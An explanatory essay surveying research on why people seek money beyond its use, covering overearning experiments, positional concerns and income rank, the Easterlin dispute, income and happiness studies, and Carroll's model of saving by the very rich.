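In November 2016, the Indian government cancelled its 500-rupee and 1,000-rupee notes at a few hours' notice. The Reserve Bank of India later reported that over 99% of them by value had come back. But the banks gave valid money in return, so even a miser who cares about his total could have happily exchanged his notes. The episode therefore shows only that few people valued the paper itself.

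### Earning more than one can use

*Overearning* (2013) reports an experiment by Christopher Hsee, who studies decisions at the University of Chicago, in which the reward lost its value. Chicago Booth Review's *Why You're Working Too Hard* (2013) describes the design. Participants sat at a computer listening to pleasant piano music, and could earn chocolates by pressing a button that interrupted the music with a noise like sawing wood. "High earners" got a chocolate for every 20 presses, and "low earners" for every 120. Afterwards the participants could eat what they had earned, but they knew from the start that they could not take any chocolates away.

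The high earners earned 10.7 chocolates on average and ate 4.3. According to HuffPost, they had predicted they would eat 3.75, which would have taken only 75 presses to earn. Their average earnings imply about 215 presses. The low earners earned 2.5 chocolates each, which took about 300 presses. This was fewer chocolates than they had expected to eat. So a sixfold difference in earning rate changed the number of presses by less than a third. Hsee and colleagues call it mindless accumulation when people work until they are tired instead of stopping when they have enough.

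This does not show that anyone wanted chocolates for their own sake. Some participants may have been bored or unsure how hungry they would be, or may have thought that the experimenter expected them to press the button. A second experiment suggests that they had not thought about how much they wanted. People earned jokes, and had to read all of them within three minutes. The best number to earn was 6.6 on average, which left about 27 seconds for each joke. People who started straight away earned 11.3, which left about 16 seconds for each. Those whom the researchers first asked how many jokes they wanted earned 6.9, and said they were happier at the end. The question would not have made people stop sooner if they had loved accumulating.

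The Dish's *Why Work Without Reward?* (2014) reports that the researchers compare overearning to overeating. For most of history, people earned so little that they had to work as much as they could, so a rule of working until tired did no harm. That rule could now lead people to earn too much, whether they inherited it or each generation learned it. Hsee told Chicago Booth Review that applying the results to real life is only "a possibility".

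An earlier experiment used points, which are closer to money than chocolates are. *Medium Maximization* (Hsee, Yu and colleagues, 2003) defines a medium as a token that people receive for their effort, with no value except what they can trade it for. In one of the paper's studies, as described on AcaWiki, students could work six minutes for a gallon of vanilla ice cream or seven minutes for a gallon of pistachio, and about three quarters chose the vanilla. Another group could earn 60 points in six minutes or 100 points in seven. Between 50 and 99 points bought the vanilla, and 100 bought the pistachio. The work and the ice cream were the same as before, but more than half the students now worked the extra minute.

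Hsee and colleagues attribute this to an "illusion of advantage". The longer task earned about 14 points a minute and the shorter one 10, and the students seem to have responded to this rate even though the points were useless once they had bought the ice cream. The students may also have taken the higher price as a sign that pistachio was the better flavour. In that case they misjudged the ice cream, and their choice isn't evidence that they valued points for their own sake.

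The effect does not appear in everyone. Hsieh (2013), in *Means versus Ends*, asked 69 people to choose between two branches of a bank selling the same certificate of deposit. One branch was five minutes away and gave $100 at once. The other was six minutes away and gave $150 after three years. In some versions the rewards came with 100 and 150 points that had no further use. Before choosing, participants read an article arguing either that the economy can change or that its basic nature is fixed.

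| Article | Chose the $150 without points | Chose the $150 with points |
|---|---|---|
| The economy can change | 16% | 53% |
| The economy is fixed | 50% | 42% |

With about 17 people in each group, the pattern could easily be less stable than it looks. Choosing the $150 is not clearly a mistake, because waiting for it is equivalent to earning about 14% a year. INSEAD Knowledge's *Your Money or Your Points* describes four types of customer found in data from a major US airline, with markedly different attitudes to loyalty schemes.

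People may also enjoy a rising number that has never bought them anything. Tu and Hsee (2018), in *Hedonomics*, report that video game players are happier and more eager to continue when their score goes from 10 to 20, 40, 80, 160 and 320 than when it rises by 100 each time, even if the score is meaningless. After six steps the first player has 320 points and the second has 600, so players seem to respond to the rate of growth. Savings that earn compound interest also grow faster and faster, which may be part of their appeal. The game finding counts against the idea that a token's appeal comes entirely from what it buys, though players may still take a rising score as evidence of skill.

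Another group of money experiments has replicated poorly. Psychologists had reported that faint or indirect reminders of money, such as a picture of banknotes in the background, changed people's attitudes and made them less helpful. In 2014 the Many Labs project repeated one of these studies with 36 samples of participants and found no effect. Lodder and colleagues (2019) combined 246 experiments and found an effect close to zero in the preregistered ones. Two preregistered replications also failed to confirm that people enjoy music less after thinking of their time as money. These failures do not weaken the chocolate or ice cream studies, in which people made real choices about rewards, but they do remove apparent evidence that merely thinking about money has a special effect on the mind.

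### How learning differs from selection

Like an evolved drive, a learned attachment to money can outlast its usefulness. Natural selection takes many generations, but a chimpanzee can learn the value of a poker chip in a single experiment. Allport pointed out that one accident or battle can leave a person with a lifelong phobia.

Learned attachments should also be easier to reverse, because people keep learning. A token that can no longer be exchanged for anything usually loses its appeal within its owner's lifetime, whereas an inherited drive reappears in each generation. There are exceptions, such as phobias and compulsions, which Allport thought often resist both insight and treatment. But even a learned attachment that lasts for life is not passed on genetically. A miser's daughter may learn thrift from his example, or just as easily learn to spend.

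Selection and learning also have different starting points. Selection can favour any taste that leaves more descendants, even if nothing in the animal's mind made it attractive before. Learning has to begin with something the person already finds rewarding, such as food or warmth. If Byrnes is right that approval is an inborn reward, it could also begin with praise. A boy whose father admired every coin he put in a jar might come to love saving without ever having been poor, and he would have learned that love through an inborn concern with what others think of him. Another boy might become just as miserly because he once went hungry. Only the first boy's attachment should weaken if the people he admires come to despise hoarding.

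## Relative rank against absolute wealth

A miser can enjoy his hoard whatever other people have, but a man who wants to be the richest person in town also cares how much his neighbours have. Economists use the term positional concern for caring how much one has compared with others, separately from the total amount one has. They call a good positional if people care a great deal about having more of it than others do.

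The best-known evidence comes from a survey by Sara Solnick and David Hemenway (1998), *Is More Always Better?*. They asked 257 students, staff and faculty at the Harvard School of Public Health to choose between two worlds. In one, they would earn $50,000 a year while others earned $25,000. In the other, they would earn $100,000 while others earned $200,000. Prices were the same in both worlds, so the larger income would buy twice as much. About half chose the $50,000.

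People answered differently about holidays. Only about one in five would rather have two weeks off while others had one than four weeks off while others had eight.

### How much weight on the comparison

A simple utility function shows how much someone must care about the comparison to choose the smaller income. Let *y* be a person's own income, *Y* other people's income, and *w* the weight she puts on the ratio between them:

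*U* = (1 − *w*) ln *y* + *w* ln(*y*/*Y*).

The logarithm makes every doubling of income count equally. Moving from the first world to the second doubles her own income, which adds (1 − *w*) ln 2. But it also cuts the ratio from 2 to 1/2, which costs her *w* ln 4, or 2*w* ln 2. The two worlds tie when

1 − *w* = 2*w*,

so *w* = 1/3. The holiday question has the same proportions and therefore the same tying point. If the formula is roughly right, about half the respondents put more than a third of the weight on comparison when they thought about income, but only a fifth did when they thought about time off.

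The share of people who choose rank also depends on its price. Suppose the choice is between $110,000 when others earn $200,000 and $100,000 when others earn $85,000. The formula can be rewritten as ln *y* − *w* ln *Y*, so these worlds tie at

*w* = ln(110/100) / ln(200/85) ≈ 0.11.

Someone who would never halve her income to get ahead might well give up a tenth of it.

Later surveys agree that people care more about relative position for some goods than for others, but they sometimes disagree about which. *Mea Culpa*, an Overcoming Bias blog post that collects such results, quotes a 2005 survey in which Solnick and Hemenway found that health and safety were among the least positional matters. Respondents cared more about comparison for desirable things, such as restaurant meals, than for unpleasant ones, such as dental procedures. They also gave more positional answers about public goods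 than private ones, while other researchers have found houses and cars more positional than public goods. The 2005 survey found no significant effect of age, sex or income. Another survey in the post found that women cared more than men about relative income, and that students of economics, law and social science made more positional choices than students of technology and natural science.

Nobody in these surveys gives up any money. *Is relative income of overriding importance for individuals?* argues that the answers depend on the survey's design and on what respondents know, and that people's actual choices reveal an interest in real income. Respondents may also read more into the question than it contains. Someone who imagines earning half as much as everyone else may picture herself failing at her job and choose $50,000 to avoid that.

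### Neighbours, colleagues and tax records

Luttmer's *Neighbors as Negatives* (2004) matched American couples' ratings of their own happiness, on a scale from 1 to 7, with average earnings in their areas, which had about 150,000 inhabitants each. The couples answered in 1987–88 and again in 1992–94. Among couples with the same income, those in higher-earning areas were less happy.

In the analysis by Luttmer that does most to correct for errors in measuring people's own income, happiness rises by 0.365 points for each unit of the logarithm of own income and falls by 0.279 points for each unit of the logarithm of neighbours' earnings. Dividing the second number by the first gives a *w* of about 0.76 in the formula above, more than twice the weight at which Solnick and Hemenway's worlds tie. The estimates are rough enough that *w* could be 1, in which case only income relative to neighbours'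 earnings would matter.

Homeowners, who gain when house prices rise, were affected by richer neighbours about as much as renters, so high house prices probably don't explain why people with richer neighbours were less happy. When Luttmer followed the same people over time, the estimate was similar but less certain. The effect of neighbours' earnings on happiness was stronger among people who socialised with a neighbour at least once a month, at −0.314 against −0.121 for the rest, while seeing friends from elsewhere made no clear difference. Luttmer also looked at answers that depend less on what people mean by "happy", since people in rich areas might set a higher standard for it. People with richer neighbours worried more about paying their bills and argued more with their spouses about money, but their self-reported health was no worse.

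*Inequality at Work* (Card, Mas and colleagues, 2011) reports an experiment on coworkers instead of neighbours. In 2008 a newspaper, the Sacramento Bee, launched a website where anyone could look up the pay of any California state employee. The researchers emailed a random selection of University of California employees about the site, and a few days later surveyed both those who had been emailed and those who had not. The email raised the share of people who had used the site from 19% to almost 50%, and most of the new users looked up colleagues in their own department.

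Among people paid less than the median for their department and type of job, the email lowered satisfaction with pay and work by about a tenth of a standard deviation. It also raised the share who said they were very likely to look for a new job by 4.3 percentage points, an increase of about a fifth. These averages include people who never visited the site, so the effect on those who did was probably larger. The email did not make people paid above the median any happier. Dissatisfaction was also more closely related to a person's rank in the department than to the size of the pay gap.

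Only about 20% of employees answered the survey. The phrase "pay inequality" in the email might also have made people unhappy by itself, so Card and colleagues sent some employees a similar email about a site that listed only top administrators' salaries. That email had no such effect on lower-paid employees.

Something like this experiment happened across Norway in 2001, when tax records became easy to search online. Perez-Truglia (2020), in *The Effects of Income Transparency on Well-Being*, used surveys from 1985 to 2013 and found that the change widened the gap in happiness between richer and poorer people by 29%, and the gap in life satisfaction by 21%. Unlike the California email, the Norwegian change affected what other people knew about a person as well as what she knew about them. Richer Norwegians may have enjoyed the comparison itself, or better treatment from people who had looked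 them up.

Evidence from behaviour agrees with the survey answers, though there is less of it. *The Power of Positional Concerns* (2008) reports that professional athletes paid less than the average performed worse the further their pay fell below it. In *Status Goods* (2018), Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues worked with an Indonesian bank that offered some well-off customers a platinum credit card and others an upgrade with the same benefits but no prestigious name. About one in five accepted the platinum card, compared with about one in seven for the plain upgrade.

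Customers tended to use the platinum card where other people could see it. When the bank told some of them that it had made platinum easier to get, they became more interested in a more exclusive card. In further experiments, Bursztyn and colleagues found that raising people's self-esteem reduced their demand for status goods. This suggests that part of the appeal is how these goods make people feel about themselves, since higher self-esteem would not make a prestigious card less useful for impressing others.

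### Rank or amount

Someone who compares herself with others might care about the size of the gap or only about her rank. A person who earns $20,000 while two others earn $30,000 and $40,000 is in third place. If the others' incomes rise to $40,000 and $50,000, she is still third, but further behind.

In *Money and Happiness* (2010), Boyce, Brown and Moore tested whether life satisfaction depends only on income rank, using 86,679 observations of British adults. They scored each person by the share of others who earned less, so the lowest earner scored 0 and the highest scored 1. Going from bottom to top raised life satisfaction by about 0.3 standard deviations. With this score included, income itself did not predict life satisfaction (its coefficient was −0.006). In comparing incomes, people also seemed to give those above them about 1.75 times the weight of those below.

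Rank and income were closer as predictors of life satisfaction than these coefficients suggest. Rank and the other characteristics in the analysis together explained 8.38% of the differences in life satisfaction, while income and those same characteristics explained 8.26%. When Boyce and colleagues followed the same people from year to year, the effect of rank fell to 0.06 standard deviations, though it was still larger than the effect of income.

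FitzRoy and Nolan (2021), in *Income Status and Life Satisfaction*, used the same British survey with later years added and different comparison groups. They found that people's own income, the average income of their group and their rank within it usually all mattered. When they used groups more like those of Boyce and colleagues, own income again seemed not to matter, so the result depends partly on whom researchers assume people compare themselves with. FitzRoy and Nolan also object that if only rank mattered, giving money to the poorest households without changing their order would not make them any better off, which they consider clearly implausible.

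*Social status and the relationship between income rank and well-being* (Quispe-Torreblanca, De Neve and Brown, 2026) is the largest comparison so far, using Gallup data on more than 90,000 people in 109 countries. Income and rank are hard to separate within a single country, where their average correlation is 0.97. Pooling countries makes this easier, because a middling income in Norway would be a very high one in Malawi. In the pooled data, going from the bottom to the top of a country's incomes raised people's rating of their lives by about 0.97 points on a ten-point scale, while absolute income had no clear effect. Rank also predicted well-being better than measures of how far people's incomes were behind those of others.

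Two of their checks weaken the result. Income regained its effect when they left out national characteristics such as health spending, which capture much of what national wealth provides. Rank lost its effect when they adjusted incomes for household size. They suggest that people compare the incomes they can see, without adjusting for household size. But adjusted income is a better measure of what a household can buy, so the loss of the rank effect remains a concern.

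Some of the support comes from within a single country. Brady, Curran and Carpiano (2023), in *A test of the predictive validity of relative versus absolute income*, followed the same Americans over time and found that relative income had a much larger effect than absolute income on health, distress and life satisfaction.

### The Easterlin dispute

Comparison with others might explain a puzzle about economic growth. In 1974 the economist Richard Easterlin observed that richer people are happier than poorer people in the same country, but that a country's average happiness does not seem to rise as it grows richer. If happiness depended only on relative income, growth would not raise average happiness, because growth cannot put everybody above the average.

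A weight on comparison below 1 can also produce something like this. When all incomes double, the ratios between them stay the same, so only the part of satisfaction that depends on absolute income rises. By Luttmer's estimates, doubling one person's income would raise her happiness by about 0.25 points on the seven-point scale, while doubling everyone's would raise it by only about 0.06. A national survey could easily miss so small a change over several decades when much else was changing.

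Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers (2008), in *Economic Growth and Subjective Well-Being*, disputed the observation itself. Using data from more countries, they found that people in rich countries are happier than people in poor ones, and that the gap is about what the difference between rich and poor people within a country would predict. They also found that happiness had tended to rise where incomes grew, though they accepted that the United States was an exception. Easterlin and Kelsey O'Connor replied in 2020 that their critics had relied on comparisons between countries and on short-term booms and recessions. They argued that over long periods, happiness did not rise faster in countries whose economies grew faster.

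Few researchers now dispute that people in richer countries rate their lives more highly. In Quispe-Torreblanca and colleagues' data, the gap between the richest and poorest quarters of countries is about two points. Researchers still disagree about whether long-run growth raises life satisfaction, especially in countries that are already rich. FitzRoy and Nolan report that average life satisfaction in the US has declined while the gains from growth have gone mainly to the richest. They also point to rising inequality and weakening social ties as causes, but national trends alone can't show how much of the decline each explains.

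### Competing for rank without a taste for it

People who care a great deal about rank may want it only as a means to other things. Harold Cole, George Mailath and Andrew Postlewaite (1992), in *Social Norms, Savings Behavior, and Growth*, built a model in which people compete for rank even though they have no taste for it. People in the model care only about what they and their descendants consume. Husbands and wives share what they have, and some women bring more to a marriage than others, in goods that can't be bought on a market. Every woman would prefer a richer husband, so the richest man marries the woman who brings most, the second richest marries the next, and so on. A son's marriage therefore depends on his family's wealth rank, and parents save more than they otherwise would to raise it.

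In a made-up example, two families each have a son, and the sons compete for two possible marriages, one worth 20 units more than the other. Each family can save extra, at a net cost of 5 units after counting what the savings are worth to it later. If neither family saves extra, each son has an even chance of the better marriage, so his expected gain is 10 units.

| | The other family saves no extra | The other family saves extra |
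|---|---|---|
| Save no extra | 10 | 0 |
| Save extra | 15 | 5 |

Each family is better off by 5 units if it saves extra, whatever the other family does. So both save, the sons' chances remain even, and each family ends up with 5 units instead of 10. The families would stop competing at once if wealth no longer decided marriages. But an economist watching them would conclude that they cared about rank, and a utility function that included rank would predict their savings very well.

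In another stable outcome of the model, sons inherit their standing whatever their wealth, and a family that marries for money loses its standing. Families then have no reason to save to raise their rank. So people with identical tastes could compete for wealth in one society and show little interest in it in another. This might partly explain why Quispe-Torreblanca and colleagues found that income rank has more than three times as large an effect on well-being in the most materialistic countries they studied, and an effect about 80% smaller where people are most active in civic life. But an evolved taste for respect could produce the same pattern if wealth earns more respect in some countries than in others.

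Rank probably improved marriage prospects for much of human history. Redhead and Power (2022), in *Social hierarchies and social networks in humans*, cite research among the Tsimane of lowland Bolivia, where men of high standing married younger and had more marital partners. But this would explain an evolved taste for rank as much as a reasoned decision to seek it.

### Other people's incomes as information

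Larry Samuelson (2004), in *Information-Based Relative Consumption Effects*, gives an evolutionary reason for comparison that doesn't depend on rivalry. A forager who finds half a basket of berries doesn't know whether he has done well or there are richer bushes over the hill. If his neighbours come home with full baskets, there probably are richer bushes, and he should look further. If foragers tend to give this clue too little weight, selection can make half a basket less satisfying when others have more. In Samuelson and Swinkels's model, selection can produce a direct taste for food in a similar way.

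People can also use the clue consciously, in which case they may welcome another person's success. The economist Albert Hirschman compared this to a driver stuck in a tunnel who gains hope when the next lane begins to move. FitzRoy and Nolan found such a "tunnel effect" among British people under 45, whose satisfaction rose with the incomes of their comparison group. According to *Standing in Others' Shoes*, other people's income lowers well-being in developed countries but has a positive effect or none in developing countries and those moving from communism to a market economy. Where everyone's prospects are changing quickly, a neighbour's new car may be a sign that one's own income will rise too.

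### Telling the explanations apart

A taste for rank, a contest for marriages and conscious use of information lead to different predictions in some situations.

| Situation | Rank decides marriages | Others' incomes are a guide to one's own prospects | Taste for rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| A young worker learns that colleagues earn more | Discontent if they are rivals in marriage | Pleasure | Discontent |
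| A neighbour wins a lottery | Discontent if his family is a rival | No effect | Discontent |
| Higher earners pull further ahead, with the order unchanged | No effect | Some effect | No effect |
| A couple has no marriages left to arrange | No more interest in rank | Interest while prospects can change | Interest continues |

Card and colleagues designed their experiment partly to test the first prediction. Someone who uses colleagues' pay as a guide to her own future should be pleased to learn that they earn more, but the lower-paid employees became less satisfied. The result counts against information as the main explanation in the workplace, though Card and colleagues point out that a worker might expect a raise and still report being unhappy with her present pay. The result also doesn't prove that workers care about rank, because an employee who learns that her department pays her less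 than her colleagues has a good reason to look for another job, even if she doesn't mind being last.

A Dutch lottery that gives prizes to ticket-holders in a randomly chosen postcode comes close to the second case. As Card and colleagues note, Peter Kuhn and his coauthors found in 2011 that people were no less happy when their neighbours won. If people cared about rank, their neighbours' wins should have made them less happy, unless one windfall was too small to change anyone's idea of who was richer. But people without tickets bought more cars if they lived next door to a winner, perhaps to keep up or perhaps just because they had seen a car they liked.

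The finding that rank matters more than the size of the gap, if it holds up, is evidence against both Samuelson's explanation and conscious use of information. Full baskets next door are a sign of better local conditions than slightly fuller ones, so an evolved response to them should depend on amounts. Luttmer's data allow another rough check. If neighbours' earnings are a clue to local conditions, newcomers should be most sensitive to them, because they know least about the area. The effect was −0.207 for people who had lived in their homes for less than seven years and −0.156 for those who had stayed longer, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

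But a contest for marriages depends on rank, so we need another way to separate a taste for rank from the contest. Luttmer's couples help because they were already married. Their neighbours' earnings bothered them equally whether or not they had children under 18 at home. People who stayed single throughout had the most to gain from rank in the marriage market, yet the effect among them was smaller and not statistically significant. Under the model we would expect the opposite, although the single people may simply have paid less attention to their neighbours.

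Rank affects more than marriage. It can also decide who gets into a good school, whose complaint the council answers first and who gets a bank loan. A fair test of whether people want rank for its own sake would need people who no longer gain any of these advantages from it, such as a childless widower who has moved to a town where nobody knows how rich he is. If he were still pleased to find that he was richer than his new neighbours, he would probably be enjoying the rank itself, whether he had inherited the taste or learned it.

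## Why the very rich go on seeking wealth

Someone with several hundred million dollars can already buy almost anything for sale, so the very rich are a good test of whether people want wealth for its own sake. Many of them still work long hours to get more. Economists use the word "satiation" both for the point where more money stops adding to a person's satisfaction and for the point where the person stops seeking it. But a person may go on earning out of habit after money has stopped making her happier, like the people who earned more chocolates than they could eat, or she may retire early although another million would have pleased her.

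### Whether more money stops adding to happiness

Kahneman and Deaton (2010), in *High income improves evaluation of life but not emotional well-being*, analysed more than 450,000 answers to a daily Gallup survey of Americans. People rated their lives on a ladder from 0 (the worst possible life) to 10 (the best possible), and said whether they had felt happy, worried or sad the day before. The ladder ratings kept rising with income. They were 0.23 points higher among people earning $90,000 to $120,000 than among those earning $60,000 to $90,000, and another 0.23 points higher among people earning more than $120,000. Daily feelings were no better in the top group than in the one below it, and Kahneman and Deaton concluded that daily feelings stop improving with income at about $75,000 a year.

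Matthew Killingsworth, a happiness researcher at the University of Pennsylvania, suspected that the yes-or-no questions missed differences in happiness among high earners, because more than 80% of their answers about positive feelings were already the best possible. In *Experienced well-being rises with income, even above $75,000 per year* (Killingsworth, 2021), he instead used a phone app to ask 33,391 working Americans at random moments how they felt, on a continuous scale from "very bad" to "very good". Across their 1.7 million reports, happiness rose steadily with the logarithm of income, and the slope was almost identical below $80,000 (0.109) and above it (0.110).

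Kahneman and Killingsworth then reanalysed the phone data together, with the psychologist Barbara Mellers as referee, and found both patterns (Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers 2023, *Income and emotional well-being*). Among the least happy 15 to 20% of people, happiness rose with income up to about $100,000 and then hardly at all. They suggest that money doesn't relieve the miseries that remain at that point, such as bereavement and depression. For most people happiness went on rising, and among the happiest 30% it rose faster above $100,000 than below. Kahneman and Deaton's questions could distinguish miserable people from the rest but not contented people from very happy ones, much as an easy memory test can detect dementia but can't rank healthy people.

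Income has a small effect on how people feel. The typical person with a household income of $250,000 scored only about five points higher on a 100-point scale than the typical person with $15,000. In the Gallup data, a fourfold difference in income affected people's feelings less than a third as much as a headache did.

The result also depends on where researchers look for a plateau. Bennedsen (2024), in *Income and emotional well-being*, used the same phone data but estimated from the data the income at which the slope could change, instead of fixing it at $100,000. The best-fitting point lay between $175,000 and $250,000, and above it happiness was flat even among the happiest people. But only about 9% of participants reported incomes of $250,000 or more, and the app recorded incomes in bands, only three of which were at that level. Bennedsen calls for more research before drawing a firm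 conclusion. *Machine learning in the prediction of human wellbeing* gives some support to the view that happiness keeps rising with income. Its algorithms assume no particular curve, and their results followed the usual logarithmic one, though the incomes it plots for Britain and Germany stop at 180,000 pounds or euros.

None of this covers the very rich. In 2024 Killingsworth compared the life satisfaction of people in the phone study with that of two wealthy groups from older research. According to CBS News' *Yes, money can buy happiness*, people earning about $30,000 or less rated their lives at about 4 on a seven-point scale, people earning about $500,000 rated them above 5, and multimillionaires came close to 6. Knowledge at Wharton's *Can money buy happiness for millionaires* adds that the gap between the wealthy and middle earners was nearly three times the gap between middle and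 low earners.

Part of this gap may come from comparing different surveys. For *Happiness of the Very Wealthy*, Diener, Horwitz and Emmons (1985) wrote to 100 people on the Forbes list of the richest Americans, which in 1983 began at $125 million, and received 49 replies. Those who replied were 66 years old on average, while everyone in the phone study was working and no older than 65. Diener and colleagues compared them with people chosen from telephone directories in the same places. The rich said they were happy 77% of the time and the comparison group 62%. But on another measure 37% of the rich were less happy than the average person in the comparison group, and one man who had made an enormous fortune could not remember ever having been happy.

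The second wealthy group took part in a survey for a large financial institution. In *The Amount and Source of Millionaires’ Wealth (Moderately) Predict Their Happiness*, Donnelly, Zheng and colleagues (2018) analysed that survey and a similar one from the following year, each covering about 2,000 millionaires in 17 countries. In the first, people with $3 million to $7.9 million were no more satisfied than people with $1.5 million to $2.9 million. Those with $8 million to $14.9 million were slightly more satisfied. Those above $15 million were also more satisfied, but that difference could easily be chance. Average satisfaction in the most and least satisfied wealth groups differed by less than 0.2 points on the seven-point scale. In the second survey, only people with more than $10 million were happier than those with $1 million to $1.9 million. So a tenfold difference in wealth among millionaires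 mattered much less than the step from high earners to millionaires in Killingsworth's comparison, which is odd if one smooth curve connects them all. More than a third of the millionaires in the first survey had personal incomes under $50,000.

Happier people may also become richer, and none of these studies can rule this out. Killingsworth's best guess is that money helps by giving people control over their lives. In the 2021 data, people's sense of control accounted for 74% of the link between income and happiness. This fits an observation in The Hustle's *How much money does happiness cost in 2026?* that people who earn more are happier outside work but no happier during it.

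Even if happiness never levels off as people get richer, that would be a poor explanation of why a billionaire wants another $100 million. On a logarithmic curve, the effect of a gain depends on its size relative to what a person already has. If Killingsworth's slope for income held for wealth too, going from $1 billion to $1.1 billion would raise happiness by 0.11 × ln 1.1, or about a hundredth of a standard deviation, which nobody would notice.

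### How much people say they want

Most people say they would stop long before a billion dollars. Bain and Bongiorno (2022), in *Evidence from 33 countries challenges the assumption of unlimited wants*, asked nearly 8,000 people to imagine their "absolutely ideal life" and how much money they would want in it. To keep people from thinking of the long hours or crimes it might take to get rich, they asked about a lottery. The prizes rose tenfold at a time from $10,000 to $100 billion, and participants knew that the chance of winning was the same for each (Bain, *How much money do people want to achieve their ideal life?*, 2022).

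In 86% of the countries, most people chose $10 million or less, and in India and Russia most chose $1 million or less. Between 8% and 39% chose the top prize of $100 billion, depending on the country. An economist who assumes that people always want more would expect everyone to choose it, since they gave up nothing by choosing a larger prize. But the lottery was imaginary, and some people may have given a modest answer to avoid looking greedy. The top prize would also have made the winner the richest person in the world, and many people's ideal life doesn't include that much attention.

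Those who chose the top prize tended to be young city-dwellers who valued power, success and independence. They were more common in countries that accept unequal power. People in those countries also paid more for status in the card game of Huberman and colleagues. China was an exception, according to a University of Exeter release, because few people there wanted the top prize. People who chose the top prize were more likely to say they would use the money to help others, but they did not rank helping others any higher among their values.

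Donnelly and colleagues asked millionaires how much more wealth would raise their happiness by one point on a ten-point scale. About 37% said that no increase would, which could mean either that they had enough or that no realistic sum would make a difference. Among the rest, the most common answer was double what they had. To reach a perfect ten, the most common answer was ten times what they had. The answers did not vary with wealth, so people with $10 million were about as likely as people with $1 million to want double what they had. If someone keeps wanting double, the sum she thinks would be enough grows in proportion to her fortune.

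Wealth may have raised these people's wants, or people whose wants never level off may be more likely to become rich. Someone content with $10 million will often sell the business and stop there, so the larger fortunes go to people who want more. Bain found that answers to the lottery question hardly varied with social and economic position. This is weak evidence against the idea that wealth raises wants, since a survey of ordinary communities probably included few multimillionaires.

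### Carroll's puzzle

In *Why Do the Rich Save So Much?* (2000), the economist Christopher Carroll argued that the standard theories of saving can't explain how much the rich save. In the life-cycle theory, people save while they work in order to spend when they retire, so someone with ten times the lifetime income should have about ten times the wealth and should run it down in old age. But the rich have far more wealth relative to their income than other people do, and they go on accumulating it when they are old. In another theory, parents save because they care about their descendants' spending as much as their own, but this does not explain why rich people without children also die with large fortunes.

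Carroll's answer was to put wealth itself into the utility function. People get satisfaction from what they spend and also from what they keep. The simplest version uses a person with total means of *m*, who spends *c* and keeps *w*, so that *c* + *w* = *m*. Let her satisfaction be

*U* = −1/*c* + ln *w*.

Spending one more unit adds 1/*c*² to her satisfaction, and keeping one more unit adds 1/*w*. She does best when the two are equal, because otherwise she could gain by moving a unit from one use to the other. This gives

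*w* = *c*².

| Total means | Spends | Keeps | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 110 | 10 | 100 | 91% |
| 10,100 | 100 | 10,000 | 99% |

If a unit is $100,000, the richest person in the table has about a billion dollars, spends $10 million of it and keeps the rest. All three people have the same tastes, but the richest keeps 99% because the appeal of more spending fades faster than the appeal of more wealth. Spending ten times as much cuts the satisfaction from one more unit of spending to a hundredth, while having ten times the wealth cuts the satisfaction from one more unit of wealth only to a tenth. Very high saving therefore doesn't prove that the rich are greedier than other people.

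The first row is unrealistic, since people of modest means don't keep half of everything they will ever have. Carroll's full model deals with this by adding a constant to wealth. If the last term becomes ln(*w* + 100), the best choice is *w* + 100 = *c*², and anyone with 10 units or fewer spends everything. A person with 110 units spends 14 and keeps 96, or 87%, and the billionaire still keeps about 99%. So a desire for wealth that everyone shares might affect only the behaviour of the rich.

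The model describes the desire for wealth but doesn't explain where it comes from. Carroll allowed that people might want wealth as an end, or might want the power and standing that unspent wealth brings. The desire is terminal in the first case, as with a man whose savings have turned from a means into an end, and may be instrumental in the second, though people would save the same amount in both.

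### The same savings for other reasons

Under this formula, many motives lead to the same saving. If *w* is what a mother leaves to her children, and ln *w* is the pleasure she takes in leaving it, she still keeps *c*². If *w* is a founder's shares in his company, and each share carries a vote, ln *w* can stand for his pleasure in control. Someone who cares about rank, measured as her wealth relative to other people's average wealth, *W*, has the term ln(*w*/*W*) = ln *w* − ln *W*. Her saving doesn't change *W*, so ln *W* doesn't affect her decision, and she also keeps *c*².

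An economist with perfect records of what these people earned and spent could not tell them apart. Telling them apart requires other evidence.

| Why the money stays unspent | What else should then be true |
|---|---|
| Love of wealth itself | The owner parts with it reluctantly, even when death is near |
| Rank | Losing half hurts less if everyone else loses half too |
| Control of a company | The owner sells shares readily if he can keep the votes |
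| Bequests | Childless people keep less, and parents give early when that saves tax |
| Precaution | Saving stops once the fortune would cover any likely disaster |
| Assets that grow unsold | Wealth rises although the owner does little to increase it |

Some fortunes grow without their owners trying to increase them. A person with $1 billion that earns 5% a year after inflation could spend $10 million a year and have about $2.3 billion after twenty years. She would have to spend $50 million a year, or $137,000 a day, to stop getting richer. Using Norwegian tax records, Andreas Fagereng and colleagues (2019) found that rich and less rich people saved about the same share of their income if rises in the prices of assets they already owned were left out. The rich saved much more only when the researchers counted those gains, because the rich own more of the assets that rise in price and don't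 sell them. American tax law gives the rich a further reason not to sell, because heirs owe no tax on gains made before the owner died.

The Norwegian result resolves much of Carroll's puzzle for people who are merely well off. It explains less about the largest fortunes, because a billionaire who didn't care about further gains could give the shares to charity, which in the United States also avoids the tax. MacKenzie Scott, who received Amazon shares worth about $36 billion in her 2019 divorce, had given away more than $26 billion by the end of 2025 and still had about $30 billion, because the shares kept rising. Chuck Feeney, who made his fortune from duty-free shops, gave away more than $8 billion and kept about $2 million for himself and his wife.

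Very rich people who give away much of their wealth are unusual. Forbes has found that most of the 400 richest Americans have given away less than 5% of theirs. Signers of the Giving Pledge, which Bill Gates, Melinda French Gates and Warren Buffett started in 2010, promise to give away at least half of their fortunes during their lives or at death. The Institute for Policy Studies, a left-leaning think tank, calculated in 2025 that the combined wealth of the original American signers who were still billionaires had more than doubled since 2010, after inflation. Because signers can wait until death to give, they can keep the money for as long as they have any use for it, so these records fit a love of wealth, rank or control better than indifference.

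### Why the money matters to them

Even very rich people report feeling financially insecure, so precaution may be one of their motives. Researchers at Boston College surveyed about 165 wealthy households, with an average of $78 million each. Most did not consider themselves financially secure, and on average they thought they would need about a quarter more wealth to feel secure. No ordinary misfortune costs $78 million, so if the answers are sincere, their feeling of safety no longer matches the danger they face. A miser who has come to associate saving with feeling safe would answer in the same way.

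People on the Forbes list gave Diener and colleagues more cheerful reasons. Many mentioned the freedom to choose their activities and friends, and several mentioned the chance to help others and improve the world. None named money as a major source of happiness. But people are often poor judges of their own motives, and few would tell a psychologist that they wanted to be richer than their friends.

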